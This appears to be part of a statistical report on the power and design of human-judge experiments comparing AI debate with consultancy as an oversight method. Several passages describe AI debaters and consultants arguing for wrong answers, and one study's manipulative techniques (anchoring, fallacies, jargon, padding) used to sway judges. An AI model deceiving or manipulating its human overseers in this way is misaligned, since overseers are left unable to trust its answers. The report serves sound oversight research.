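The power figures in the next table were calculated for this report from the papers' published accuracies and counts. The calculations assume that judgments are independent, that true accuracy with debate equals the published figure, and that true accuracy with consultancy is ten percentage points lower.

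| Comparison | Debate judgments | Consultancy judgments | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 154 | 96 | 46% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 87 | 76 | 30% |
| Khan and colleagues, finished transcripts | about 240 | about 240 | 84% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 448 | 448 | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | 92 | 80 | 26% |

With human debaters, Michael and colleagues found a barely significant difference between debate and consultancy (p = 0.04). The rounded accuracies, 84% for debate and 74% for consultancy, give p = 0.054, but we can work out the exact counts from the paper's error analysis. Every percentage there is a multiple of 1/24 for debates and 1/25 for consultancies, so judges must have made 24 mistakes in debates and 25 in consultancies. They were therefore right in 130 of 154 debates and 71 of 96 consultancies, which gives p = 0.043 and agrees with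 the published figure.

One more wrong verdict in the debates would have raised the p-value to 0.059, and the continuity correction that some statistical software applies by default would have raised it to 0.063. The evidence is almost equally strong in all these cases, so it makes little sense to treat the result as established below 0.05 and as a failure above it.

### Why significant results from small studies are often too large

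In a study the size of Michael's, the measured difference has to be at least about ten points to be significant. If the true difference is five points, a significant result in favor of debate will therefore overestimate it. The next table shows how large the measured difference would be, on average, in the studies that found a significant advantage for debate.

| True difference | Power | Average difference in significant studies |
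|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16% | 13 points |
| 10 points | 46% | 15 points |
| 15 points | 77% | 17 points |
| 20 points | 94% | 21 points |

When power is low, a study usually reaches statistical significance only if chance has inflated its estimate, so the significant results tend to exaggerate the effect. This exaggeration is small at high power because nearly every study is significant and few are filtered out.

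It is safer to plan a follow-up around the smallest difference that would matter in practice than around the published ten-point gap, which may be exaggerated. A team that collected 257 judgments per condition because it expected ten points would have only 31% power if the true gap were five. The published gap isn't necessarily too large, because the exaggeration comes from paying attention only to significant results, and Michael and colleagues also published their GPT-4 comparison, which found no significant difference.

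### Judgments that share a judge

These calculations underestimate how many judgments are needed if each judge gives many verdicts. A strong judge is more likely to be right each time, so a judge's fortieth verdict adds less information about judges in general than a verdict from a new judge.

The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures this resemblance as the share of the variance in verdicts that comes from differences between judges. If each judge gives *m* verdicts, the variance of average accuracy grows by a factor called the design effect:

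design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Dividing the number of judgments by the design effect gives the number of independent judgments that would be equally informative.

In the mixed-effects model described earlier, the variance of judges' general skill was 0.2 on the log-odds scale. Software often converts this variance into an intraclass correlation by dividing it by the sum of itself and the variance of the standard logistic distribution, π²/3 ≈ 3.29, which gives 0.2 / (0.2 + 3.29) = 0.057. With about 45 judgments per judge, as in the final test by Khan and colleagues, the design effect would be 3.5, and their 953 judgments would be equivalent to about 270 independent ones.

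That is probably too pessimistic, because 0.057 describes judges' underlying tendency to be right, whereas accuracy is calculated from their right and wrong verdicts. In percentages, the same variance is a standard deviation of about 5.5 points between judges. The correlation is then 0.055² / (0.84 × 0.16) = 0.023, the design effect is 2.0, and the 953 judgments provide about as much information as 480 independent ones. The true figure may lie between the two estimates, since judges differed more in consultancy than in debate. Both estimates also apply the variance from one group of judges to another group that had been screened more.

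More judgments from the same people cannot remove the uncertainty caused by differences among judges. If judges' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 5.5 points, the standard error of mean accuracy with 21 judges cannot fall below 5.5/√21, or 1.2 points, however many judgments each one makes.

A comparison between protocols is more precise when every judge uses both, because differences in general skill cancel out. The earlier calculation of this benefit assumed that debate helps every judge equally. But in the model fitted by Michael and colleagues, debate's advantage over consultancy varies between judges with a standard deviation of about 11 points, and this variation doesn't cancel out.

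Suppose 20 judges give 44 verdicts each, with an average accuracy of 84% for debate and 74% for consultancy. If all the verdicts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 2.7 points. With the published variances, it rises to 3.6 points if every judge splits their time between the protocols, and to 5.2 points if ten judges do only debates and ten do only consultancies. The power to detect the ten-point difference is 80% in the first design and 48% in the second. These figures are rough because the variance for consultancy is uncertain.

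### Judgments that share a question

Verdicts on the same question are also correlated. If the decisive quotation is easy to find in one story and ambiguous in another, most judges will get the question about the first story right, and many will get the question about the second wrong.

Michael and colleagues tested whether verdicts depended strongly on the question by comparing the variance of verdicts on the same question with the variance overall. If questions differed greatly in difficulty, verdicts on the same question would tend to agree, so their variance would be lower. In human debates, it was slightly higher, at 0.15 compared with 0.13 overall. They concluded that they had no clear evidence that the choice of question or story had a strong effect.

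The check is weak because there were only 1.45 human debates per question on average, so at most about 48 questions had more than one. With so few repeats, an intraclass correlation of 0.2 would be hard to rule out, but it would also increase the variance by only about 10%.

Khan and colleagues probably had many more judges per question. They divided their questions for human judges into sets of 153 and 47, and each judge made roughly 45 judgments, so the final test probably used the smaller set. If so, about 20 people judged each question. Rotating the questions among protocols stops an easy question from favouring one of them, but some questions may suit debate better than others, and adding judges would not average out that variation.

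The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues is an extreme case, with 369 judgments spread over only four stories. Accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% between stories, which implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.13. With 92 judgments per story, the design effect is about 13, so the 369 judgments are equivalent to about 29 independent ones for estimating how well people judge debates about detective stories in general. The standard error of overall accuracy is about 9 points, compared with 2.6 if all the judgments were independent. Four stories also give a poor estimate of how much accuracy varies between stories, so a 95% interval around the overall accuracy of 52% would run from about 22% to 82%.

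An analysis can include this source of uncertainty by giving questions their own random effects:

P(correct) = σ(β₀ + β₁*C* + *uⱼ* + *vⱼC* + *w_q* + *x_qC*)

As before, *C* marks consultancy, *uⱼ* is a judge's general skill, and *vⱼ* is the judge's extra strength or weakness in consultancy. *w_q* is how easy question *q* is, and *x_q* is how much easier or harder it becomes in consultancy. A model without *w_q* and *x_q* estimates what would happen with new judges on the same questions, but researchers usually want to know about new questions too.

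### The speaking-order result

The small number of stories matters most for the gap in accuracy between debates that the culprit's side opened (63%) and those it did not (41%). Liu and colleagues report p < 0.001 for this gap, which was larger in debates without manipulation (75% compared with 32%). They write that balancing speaking order let them estimate its effect without confounding.

But the speaking order never varied within a story. The two stories that the culprit's side opened, about the quarterback and the necklace, also had the highest accuracy. If speaking order made no difference and the researchers had picked two stories at random for the culprit's side to open, they would have had a one in six chance of picking the two with the highest accuracy. The p-value is so much smaller because the test is based on 369 people, although the order varied only between four stories. A t-test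 on the four accuracy figures gives p = 0.13.

There is a little evidence against those two stories being easier. Before the human experiment, Liu and colleagues had six AI models judge the unmanipulated debate for each story. The models were right in 5 of 12 verdicts on those two stories and 8 of 12 on the others. But those are small numbers, and models may find different stories difficult than people do or have order biases of their own.

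A first-speaker advantage is still plausible. Researchers could test it on the same four stories by letting the culprit's side speak first in half of the debates about each story. With 369 judges, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points, small enough to detect a 22-point effect easily. They would need more stories to show that the effect holds beyond these four.

### A power calculation for a different test

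Carro and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed at least 200 participants, 20 for each combination of five protocols and two kinds of prior belief. That number would give them about 81% power to detect a medium-sized interaction, meaning that the effect of a judge's prior belief differs between protocols. They ended up with 507 participants.

The calculation used a "medium" effect size of *f* = 0.25, which is large in this setting. Here *f* is the standard deviation of the effects divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes. When accuracy is near 50%, a right-or-wrong outcome has a standard deviation of 50 points, so the effects would have a standard deviation of 12.5 points. For two protocols compared directly, that is a difference of 25 points. Detecting a ten-point difference (*f* = 0.1) would require about 1,200 participants by the same calculation.

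The planned minimum of 40 people per protocol would have given only about 15% power to detect a ten-point difference between debate and consultancy. The larger final sample raised power to 26%.

The paper emphasises comparing each judge's answers before and after a session. This can be much more powerful than comparing two separate groups, because judges who don't change their minds add little noise. If 25% of judges switch answers, as they did in debate, about 190 people are enough to detect a ten-point rise in accuracy with 80% power. Comparing two separate groups at similar accuracy would take about 385 people in each.

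### Significant in one group but not in the other

In those before-and-after tests, debate raised accuracy by a significant 16.3 points and consultancy lowered it by a non-significant 2.5 points. Carro and colleagues summarise this by saying that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. Neither test compares debate with consultancy, so these results don't show that debate works better, though the summary is easy to read that way.

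The 95% interval for the change runs from about 7 to 26 points in debate and from about −17 to +12 points in consultancy. A true gain of ten points would be consistent with both intervals. The consultancy interval is wider partly because consultancy had fewer judges, but mostly because 42.5% of them switched answers.

For human judges, the paper reports a direct test between the two versions of debate but not between debate and consultancy. We can calculate one from the published counts, though the answer depends on the method:

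| What the test compares | Debate's advantage | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 8.9 points | 7.6 points | 0.25 |
| Change in accuracy | 18.8 points | 8.8 points | 0.03 |
| Final accuracy, adjusted for the first answer | 12.2 points | 7.0 points | 0.08 |

The results differ because the debate group's accuracy started ten points lower. Comparing final accuracy ignores that disadvantage, while comparing changes overcorrects for it, since a group with more wrong answers has more room to improve. The adjusted test seems the fairest of the three because it compares how the protocols would have done if both groups had started with the same accuracy. It suggests that debate helped more than consultancy but leaves a fair chance that it didn't. None of these p-values is corrected for multiple tests, and a researcher who chose among them after seeing the data could report the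 one that best supported their preferred conclusion.

The counts also suggest a different explanation for debate's advantage over consultancy, which is that fewer judges abandoned correct answers after a debate. Judges who started out wrong were no more likely to switch to the right answer after a debate (19 of 54, or 35%) than after a consultancy (16 of 39, or 41%). Of those who started out right, 4 of 38 (11%) gave up their answer after a debate, compared with 18 of 41 (44%) after a consultancy. This second difference is large (p ≈ 0.001), but I found it by looking through the counts, so it needs a new experiment to confirm it.

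The opposite error is to treat a non-significant difference as proof that two things are equal. In the test described earlier, judges who answered about a related claim came within 0.8 points of the accuracy of judges who answered about the debated claim itself. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related claims. But their interval for the difference runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points, so almost all of the benefit could have been lost.

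Michael and colleagues compare human debaters with GPT-4 and argue that more skilled debaters make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. Debate was ten points more accurate than consultancy with humans and two points less accurate with GPT-4. The difference between these results is 12 points, with a standard error of 8.3, so chance could easily explain it. The idea may well be right, but this experiment was also too small to establish it.

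### One pooled effect and four small ones

Liu and colleagues tested four manipulative techniques and found a significant shift only when they combined them.

| Technique | Judges who saw it | Shift towards the manipulative side | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 | 0.105 |
| Logical fallacies | 76 | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 | 0.201 |
| Needless jargon | 75 | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 | 0.201 |
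| Padding | 72 | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 | 0.052 |
| All four | 297 | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 | 0.002 |

Each judge saw just one technique, so this doesn't mean that the techniques work only in combination. The separate estimates are all close to the pooled one, but each comes from a quarter of the manipulated debates, which makes its standard error about twice as large. If every technique shifted verdicts by 8.6 points, each test would have had about 33% power. Even before correcting for multiple tests, there would have been about a 1% chance that all four were significant and about a 20% chance that none were. The researchers would have needed about 250 judges per technique to give each test 80% power.

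The data also can't show which technique is most effective. Padding has the largest estimated effect, but a test for differences among the four techniques gave p = 0.956.

The pooled result is less vulnerable to differences between stories than the speaking-order result, because the researchers manipulated each side equally often in every story. A story with an obvious culprit therefore helped and hurt the manipulative side about equally often. However, the researchers rewrote each manipulated debate until at least one of six AI models moved towards the manipulative side and none moved away. Manipulation without that screening might have a smaller effect on people.

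Smaller subgroups produce even weaker evidence. The 88 judges who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges (p = 0.014). Spotting manipulation might help people resist it, but this was one of six similar tests, and multiplying the p-value by six to correct for this gives 0.08. The researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so judges may also have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

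### Choosing the numbers for a new study

For a study in which every judge uses both protocols and every question appears in both, a convenient approximation combines the sources of uncertainty:

(standard error)² ≈ (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n* + *τ_J*² / *J* + *τ_Q*² / *Q*

Here *n* is the number of judgments per protocol, *J* is the number of judges and *Q* is the number of questions. *τ_J* and *τ_Q* are the standard deviations of debate's advantage across judges and across questions. The table assumes accuracies of 84% and 74%. It also assumes that *τ_J* is 10 points, which is close to the estimate above, and that *τ_Q* is 15 points, which is a guess.

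| Judges | Questions | Total judgments | Standard error | Power for ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 800 | 4.3 points | 64% |
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 3.5 points | 82% |
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 | 3.4 points | 83% |
| 40 | 80 | 1,600 | 3.1 points | 90% |

The simple formula gave a total of 514 judgments, but even 800 are not enough here. The last three designs all use 1,600 judgments, and the best one spreads them over more judges and more questions, with each judge seeing half of the questions. Whether that is worth it depends on how much work it takes to train the extra judges and find more good questions, which are scarce. A pilot could replace the guesses with rough estimates.

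Researchers should also fix the sample size in advance. Michael and colleagues collected as much data as practical limits allowed, which is understandable when each debate takes hours of skilled work. But if researchers keep checking the result and stop as soon as it is significant, they raise the risk of a false positive. With four equally spaced checks, a study of two equally good protocols would find a significant difference about 13% of the time instead of 5%. Liu and colleagues released their study in four stages, but did so to catch problems with data quality.

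A study has to recruit more judges than it needs for the analysis. Liu and colleagues excluded 8% of the people who finished, while Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507, a loss of 27%. With one judgment per person and a 27% loss, a study needs about 350 recruits per condition to end up with 257 judgments in each. If a fifth of the remaining judges are guessing, it needs about 480 usable judgments and about 650 recruits per condition.

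## Combining verdicts from several judges

The sample sizes above count every judgment separately, but when several people judge the same question, researchers can combine their verdicts into one. This may correct the mistakes of someone who skimmed the transcript or misread a quotation. How much it helps depends mainly on whether the judges make the same mistakes.

### Majority voting

Suppose three judges are each right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which happens with probability

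*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

Judges of debates in Khan's final test were right 88% of the time on average. If each judge is that accurate, a majority vote of three judges is right 96% of the time, and a majority vote of five is right 98.6% of the time. Even-sized panels are wasteful, because four such judges are exactly as accurate as three if a coin toss settles ties.

Researchers can also call in the third judge only when the first two disagree, which gives the same verdicts as always using three. Two judges who are each 88% accurate disagree on 21% of questions, so this method takes an average of 2.2 judgments per question.

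*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that the accuracy of an odd-sized panel of independent judges rises with its size and approaches 100% if each judge is right more than half the time, and falls towards zero if each is right less than half the time. The lower three rows of this table use the accuracy of individual judges on three of Liu's detective stories.

| One judge | Majority of three | Majority of five |
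|---|---|---|
| 88% | 96.0% | 98.6% |
| 72% | 80.9% | 86.2% |
| 51% | 51.5% | 51.9% |
| 29% | 20.4% | 15.0% |

In the missing-briefcase story, where 29% of judges were right, a panel of five judges who voted would identify the culprit about half as often as a single judge would. Voting makes the most common opinion more likely to win, whether or not it is correct.

### Weighting votes by confidence

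A simple majority gives a guess as much influence as a near-certain verdict. Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, describe the best alternative when judges are independent and well calibrated. Each vote gets a weight equal to the log-odds of the judge's confidence *c*:

weight = ln( *c* / (1 − *c*) )

The answer with the larger total weight wins. In one example, one student is 76% sure that a suspect is innocent, while two others are each 51% sure that the suspect is guilty. The total weight is 1.15 for innocence and 0.08 for guilt (0.04 from each student), so innocence wins, and the group should be about 75% sure of it.

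Weighting can make the combined verdict less accurate if judges are badly calibrated. Suppose one judge chooses answer A with 95% confidence and two choose B with 75% confidence. The total weights are 2.94 for A and 2.20 for B, so A wins. But Michael's judges were right in only 88% of the human debates where they were at least 95% confident. If that is the true accuracy of the judge who chose A, the correct weight for A is 1.99, and B should win.

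### Khan's pooled judgments

Khan and colleagues had four to eight judgments for each of their 47 test questions under each protocol. They tried four ways of combining them: taking the most confident judge's answer, taking the majority answer, adding up the confidence given to each answer, and adding up the squares of those confidences. To estimate the accuracy of a panel of a given size, they averaged over every panel of that size they could form from the judgments on a question.

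All four methods raised accuracy under every protocol. The two that added up the judges' confidence worked best, raising accuracy in debates from 88% to 95–98%. Debate remained more accurate than consultancy.

The improvement is large, but 47 questions is a small sample. At 88% accuracy, about six of the 47 answers would be wrong, compared with one or two after averaging. If a panel gets 46 of 47 questions right, its true accuracy could still be as low as 89%. Averaging uses the available judgments well but cannot make up for the small number of questions.

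The consultancy result also needs care because a panel's members had often heard consultants argue for opposite answers, which together amounted to something like a debate. Suppose judges are right 88% of the time with an honest consultant and 60% with a dishonest one. A panel of five would be right 89% of the time if each member's consultant were assigned independently, but 83% if all five heard the same side. An AI system that gives everyone the same wrong answer would be closer to the second case.

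### Judges who read the same transcript

Khan's judges each read a different debate, even when they judged the same question. Pooling their verdicts could therefore have made up for the judges' mistakes or for weak debating, and the researchers could not tell which mattered more.

How researchers should enlarge a panel depends on whether the judges or the debaters are the main problem. If it is the judges, several people can read one transcript. If it is the debaters, those people would all lack the same evidence, and researchers would need to generate more debates.

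Votes on the same transcript are correlated because every judge relies on the same arguments. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that as more jurors are added, the jury's accuracy approaches the probability that an ideal reader would draw the correct conclusion from that evidence.

Khan's error analysis suggests how low this ceiling might be. The honest debater's poor choice of quotations contributed to 67% of wrong debate verdicts, or about 8% of all debates. Suppose the evidence pointed to the wrong answer in those debates and to the right answer in the rest. A judge who was right 88% of the time would then have to interpret the evidence correctly about 95% of the time. Three such judges reading the same transcript would be right 91.4% of the time and five would be right 91.9% of the time, compared with 96% and 98.6% if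 their errors were independent, and no panel of any size could exceed 92%.

This calculation probably exaggerates the problem, since a weak debate doesn't necessarily mislead every careful reader. Researchers could test this directly by generating three debates on each question and having three people judge each debate. They could then compare panels whose members read the same debate with panels whose members read different debates on the same question. If the panels that read different debates were much more accurate, weak debating would be an important source of error.

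### Carro's groups of three

Carro and colleagues tested voting without collecting new data. They took 216 people from their single-judge debate experiment and two experiments involving discussion, and formed 72 groups of three, where each group's members had read the same debate. They used the verdicts people gave before any discussion.

Majority votes were right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both increases were statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). After the debate, weighted votes were right in only two more groups than majority votes, a difference that could easily be chance.

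These increases measure how much debate helped groups, which is different from how much better a group does than one judge. Among the individuals in these groups, 19.9% switched to the right answer and 6.9% switched away from it, a net gain of 13 percentage points. The majority-vote gain was 19.4 points, about what the voting formula predicts. Near 50% accuracy, each point gained by individuals adds about 1.5 points for a panel of three independent judges, so a 13-point gain becomes 19.5 points.

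To see whether voting itself helped, we need to compare groups with individuals after the debate. The published counts for the three experiments imply that 190 of 324 individuals (58.6%) were right after the debate, and groups were right about four percentage points more often. This comparison is rough because the groups included only two-thirds of those individuals, and with 72 groups the standard error of group accuracy is 5.7 percentage points.

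The sample is smaller because each group's vote counts as one result. The 216 people produced 72 verdicts. Some of these people also contributed to the single-judge result, so the voting analysis is not an independent replication of the finding that debate raises accuracy.

Voting worked much less well when most of a group's members started with a false general belief about the topic. After the debate, the majority vote was right in 30 of the 36 groups where most members had started with a true belief, but in only 15 of the 36 where most had started with a false one. Debate had raised the second number from 7, but not above chance.

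Mixing judges with different beliefs might help. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes earlier work by Ladha showing that a majority can become more accurate when voters' errors tend to offset each other, even if some voters are poorly informed.

### Discussion after the debate

Carro and colleagues also had 127 people discuss a debate in online chat rooms. Each room contained two to four judges and a neutral coordinator, who encouraged everyone to take part and ended the discussion after three to ten minutes. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards. Six people switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it.

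If we ignore that people in the same room tend to resemble each other, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of about six points to a gain of about five. So discussion could have helped a little, but probably not a lot. Average confidence rose from 66% to 71%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy widened from about 3 points to 9.

In another experiment, 105 people each joined a discussion with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that could also be due to chance, while their confidence rose by five points.

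Discussion may have added little because everyone had already read the same arguments. In the experiment by Meyen and colleagues, discussion could add more because each group member had evidence that the others lacked. Twenty-one students worked in groups of three. Each member watched a different sequence of coloured disks, all produced by the same coin, and judged whether that coin was fair or biased. After talking, the groups were as accurate as confidence-weighted voting and more accurate than a simple majority vote.

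Researchers could try this with debates by giving each person in a room a different transcript on the same question. They should record everyone's verdict before the discussion starts, because afterwards the votes are no longer independent.

### What a panel's accuracy measures

Adding judges to a panel moves its accuracy from the chance that one person gets a question right towards the share of questions that most people would get right. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) analyses a model in which voters share an accuracy that varies at random. If that accuracy averages more than half, a large group's majority vote is right more often than an individual, but its accuracy need not approach 100%.

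Single-judge accuracy and majority-vote accuracy can rank protocols differently. Suppose every judge gets the same 80% of questions right under one protocol, while each judge has an independent 70% chance of being right on every question under another. Single judges are more accurate under the first protocol (80% against 70%), but a majority vote of five judges is more accurate under the second (84% against 80%), because voting can correct mistakes that most of the panel doesn't share.

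Researchers should test the judging setup they expect to use. If one person's verdict will decide the reward during training, a panel's accuracy overstates how often the right debater will win. If a panel will decide, a single judge's accuracy can understate how often the right debater will win, or overstate it where most people share a mistake.

### More judges or more questions

When the total number of judgments is fixed, each extra judgment on an old question means one fewer on a new question. Suppose a study can collect 240 judgments, average accuracy is 80%, and accuracy varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. This example ignores differences between judges.

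| Questions | Judges per question | Standard error of average accuracy | Standard error for one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 1 | 2.6 points | 37 points |
| 80 | 3 | 2.9 points | 21 points |
| 48 | 5 | 3.2 points | 17 points |
| 24 | 10 | 3.9 points | 12 points |

Using more judges per question shows more accurately how hard each question is, but gives a less precise estimate of how well the protocol works in general. This loss of precision is the design effect described earlier, applied to questions instead of judges.

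Research on other kinds of human ratings mostly supports judging more items rather than collecting more judgments per item when the goal is a reliable comparison. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. But the best choice depends on what is being measured. In simulations comparing two AI models with human ratings, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that more items were better for determining which model won more often, while more ratings per item were better for measuring the average size of the models' errors.

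If good questions are plentiful, assigning one judge to each is the most efficient way to estimate single-judge accuracy. But good questions are often limited, and once a study has used all it can, adding more judges per question still reduces noise. A study can also assign one judge to most questions and five to a random subset. The subset would show how often judges make the same mistakes, which helps determine whether a panel would be worth its cost.

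## Comparing a result with other human studies and with model judges

With AI debaters, Michael and colleagues found that judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Khan and colleagues found 88% and 78%. Judges did better with debate only in the second study, but the two teams may have measured the same effect and got different results by chance. We should check whether chance could account for the difference before looking for another explanation.

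### Testing whether two studies disagree

The percentages that Michael's team published match only one pair of counts, 68 correct verdicts in 87 debates and 61 in 76 consultancies. From these counts, the 95% interval given earlier for debate's advantage is −14.6 to +10.4 percentage points. Khan's ten-point advantage falls just inside this interval, but a reader who rounds the upper limit to ten could as easily call it just outside.

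Which result this check gives shouldn't matter, because it treats Khan's ten points as exact when that figure also has sampling error. A better test subtracts one advantage from the other. The difference is 12.1 points. The two advantages have standard errors of 6.4 and 2.4 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(6.4² + 2.4²), or 6.8 points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +25 points (p = 0.08), so the disagreement could be entirely due to chance or could reflect a large real difference.

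The same reasoning extends to every human study that compared debate with consultancy. The standard errors below assume independent judgments.

| Comparison | Debate's advantage | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 10.5 points | 5.3 points |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | −2.1 points | 6.4 points |
| Khan and colleagues, all formats | 10 points | 2.4 points |
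| Rahman and colleagues | 10.1 points | 3.2 points |
| Carro and colleagues, final accuracy | 8.9 points | 7.6 points |

Cochran's *Q* measures how far such results scatter around their average:

*Q* = sum of (advantage − average advantage)² / (standard error)²

The average, which gives more weight to the more precise studies, is about 9 points. If all five comparisons had the same true advantage, *Q* would average 4 (one less than the number of comparisons) and would exceed 9.5 only 5% of the time. It is actually 3.4, and almost all of that comes from the GPT-4 comparison. So the five results vary no more than we would expect from chance.

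They might still differ. If debate had no advantage with Michael's GPT-4 debaters and a ten-point advantage everywhere else, this test would detect the difference only about one time in five. The average also doesn't correct for a flaw in any single study, such as Rahman's judges all doing consultancy first.

### Weak debaters

Michael's team suspected that GPT-4 debated badly. In each round, the two AI debaters together quoted an average of 127 characters of text that nobody had quoted before, compared with 362 for human debaters. Repeats made up 35% of what the AI debaters quoted and 3% of what the human debaters quoted. For how well they answered their opponents, the AI debaters scored 1.6 out of 5 from judges and the human debaters scored 2.5.

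Khan's team did much more to strengthen its debaters. In the final test, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. The team later gave the same judges debates by two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, each arguing against a copy of itself. Judges were less accurate with either model than in any of the team's experiments with GPT-4. This is fairly direct evidence that debaters' skill affects how often people reach the right answer, although the questions also changed.

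Debater skill can't fully explain the difference, though. Khan's first experiment used the same model as Michael's team, GPT-4-32k, and didn't select among several versions of an argument. Judges were still right in at least 86% of the debates they read as finished transcripts, and debate still beat consultancy. Other possible causes include better prompts, a fixed three rounds, easier questions, more practised judges and luck. Michael's 78% has a standard error of 4.4 points, so luck alone could explain most of the gap between 78% and 86%.

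### Why Parrish's judges gained nothing

The two experiments by Parrish and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the others, partly because they measured whether arguments helped judges who could already skim the story. Michael and Khan compared debate with consultancy for judges who never saw the story. Arguments could help judges who can't skim the source even if they add nothing for those who can.

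In the two-turn experiment, judges who had only the text were right 74.8% of the time. Khan's judges, given only the question and the answers, were right 60% of the time. Careful readers reach about 89%, so a debate could add at most about 14 points to the first baseline and 29 to the second.

The fixed length of Parrish's debates and the lack of questions from judges probably matter less, since Khan's debates also had a fixed length and worked just as well without questions. Parrish's debates were also shorter, but the evidence on length is mixed. When Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds for model judges, accuracy was highest after one or two, and a weak judge (GPT-3.5) got worse after that. Human judges may need longer debates, since none of the 16 who answered Khan's survey said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful.

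The studies agree that quotations help judges more than arguments do. Quotations helped Parrish's one-turn judges, but arguments didn't. Khan's GPT-4-Turbo judge did best with quotations alone, less well with quotations and arguments together, and worst with arguments alone. Among the human judges Khan surveyed, 81% said they relied mainly on quotations. Much of the benefit of debate may come from an opponent finding the passage the other side left out, though a judge who can read the story can sometimes find it unaided.

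That makes access to the text the most plausible explanation for the null results, but nobody has tested it directly. Researchers could use one set of transcripts, give a random half of the judges five minutes with each story, and withhold the transcripts from some judges in each half. If debate helped only the judges who couldn't see the story, Parrish's results would no longer conflict with the later ones.

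### Eight experiments by one team

Khan's final test was the last of eight experiments in which the same 21 people judged GPT-4 debaters.

| Start (2023) | What was new | Questions | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | First test, GPT-4-32k | 32 | 567 |
| 15 November | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 4 arguments | 16 | 152 |
| 16 November | Prompt encouraging more conflict | 16 | 170 |
| 24 November | Arguments revised after criticism; debates only | 16 | 336 |
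| 30 November | Short arguments v long ones | 32 | 578 |
| 7 December | Consultants get twice a debater's words | 16 | 318 |
| 12 December | Judges question the debaters in every session | 16 | 241 |
| 20 December | Final test, best of 16 arguments | 47 | 953 |

The accuracy range of 86% to 92% mentioned earlier comes from the seven experiments that included debates people read as finished transcripts. If the team split judgments equally among protocols, the standard error for one experiment was typically about 2.5 points. Seven experiments with identical true accuracy would then usually span 6 or 7 points by chance, which is about the same as the 6-point range observed.

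Debate also beat consultancy in all seven experiments that included both. If the protocols were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 128. The December change to word limits ruled out the possibility that debate had won only by giving judges more to read.

The same team ran all eight experiments, using new questions each time, so a lucky batch of questions is unlikely to explain the result. But the judges, the website, the source of the stories and the people writing the prompts stayed the same, and any peculiarity in them would have affected all eight results. An experiment by a second team with its own judges and prompts would therefore add more evidence than a ninth by the first team.

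### A study that stopped at the pilot stage

Published studies are also only a selection of the studies researchers run. In 2024, researchers at New York University wanted to test debate with a wider gap in expertise between debaters and judges than hiding a story from the judges creates. They asked people who couldn't program, but could search the web, to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, with AI models arguing for each. In a first pilot with GPT-4-Turbo, five people who had worked on Khan's experiments each judged two debates and two consultancies. The team then ran a second pilot of the same size with harder problems and Claude 3 Opus.

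The models were bad at defending wrong answers. When pressed to explain why a program would find a sentence starting with "I" in "Hello world", one consultant appealed to the function's abstract and metaphorical logic. On the harder problems, models made mistakes even when they had the right answer. The researchers dropped the project in that form.

The researchers didn't regard the pilots as evidence against debate. Each pilot had only ten debates and ten consultancies, so it provided little evidence of any kind. If judges were 80% accurate in both, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be 18 percentage points. The researchers stopped because judges did too well in consultancy. Debate is supposed to help when experts can mislead judges, which the experts in these pilots couldn't do.

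That is a sensible reason to abandon a setting, but doing so affects the published results. Suppose people are right 80% of the time under both protocols on a task, and researchers continue only if judges get at most seven of ten pilot consultancies right. About a third of pilots would pass, with an average consultancy accuracy of 65%. On average, those pilots would show a 15-point advantage for debate where none exists, and including them in the final analysis would bias its result towards debate.

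Using only fresh data in the final analysis removes that error but leaves a subtler one, because researchers keep the tasks where a lone consultant really does mislead people. An average over published studies therefore describes tasks that suit the comparison, and is less informative about the tasks a supervisor would face. A short public note on each abandoned pilot, like the one this team wrote, at least shows which tasks don't suit it.

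### Why model judges look steadier

Much of this uncertainty comes from the difficulty of getting enough human verdicts. A model judge removes many of the obstacles. It can judge a transcript, then judge it again with the debaters' positions swapped and no memory of the first attempt. It can judge every question under every protocol. Its instructions and settings stay fixed, and it doesn't get tired over weeks of judging.

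Model judges are also cheap, so studies can collect many more decisions from them. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models. Khan's team used 47 questions in its final human test but 400 to test model judges, and it also used model judges to run a tournament among 20 versions of its debaters. No human study has compared nearly that many versions.

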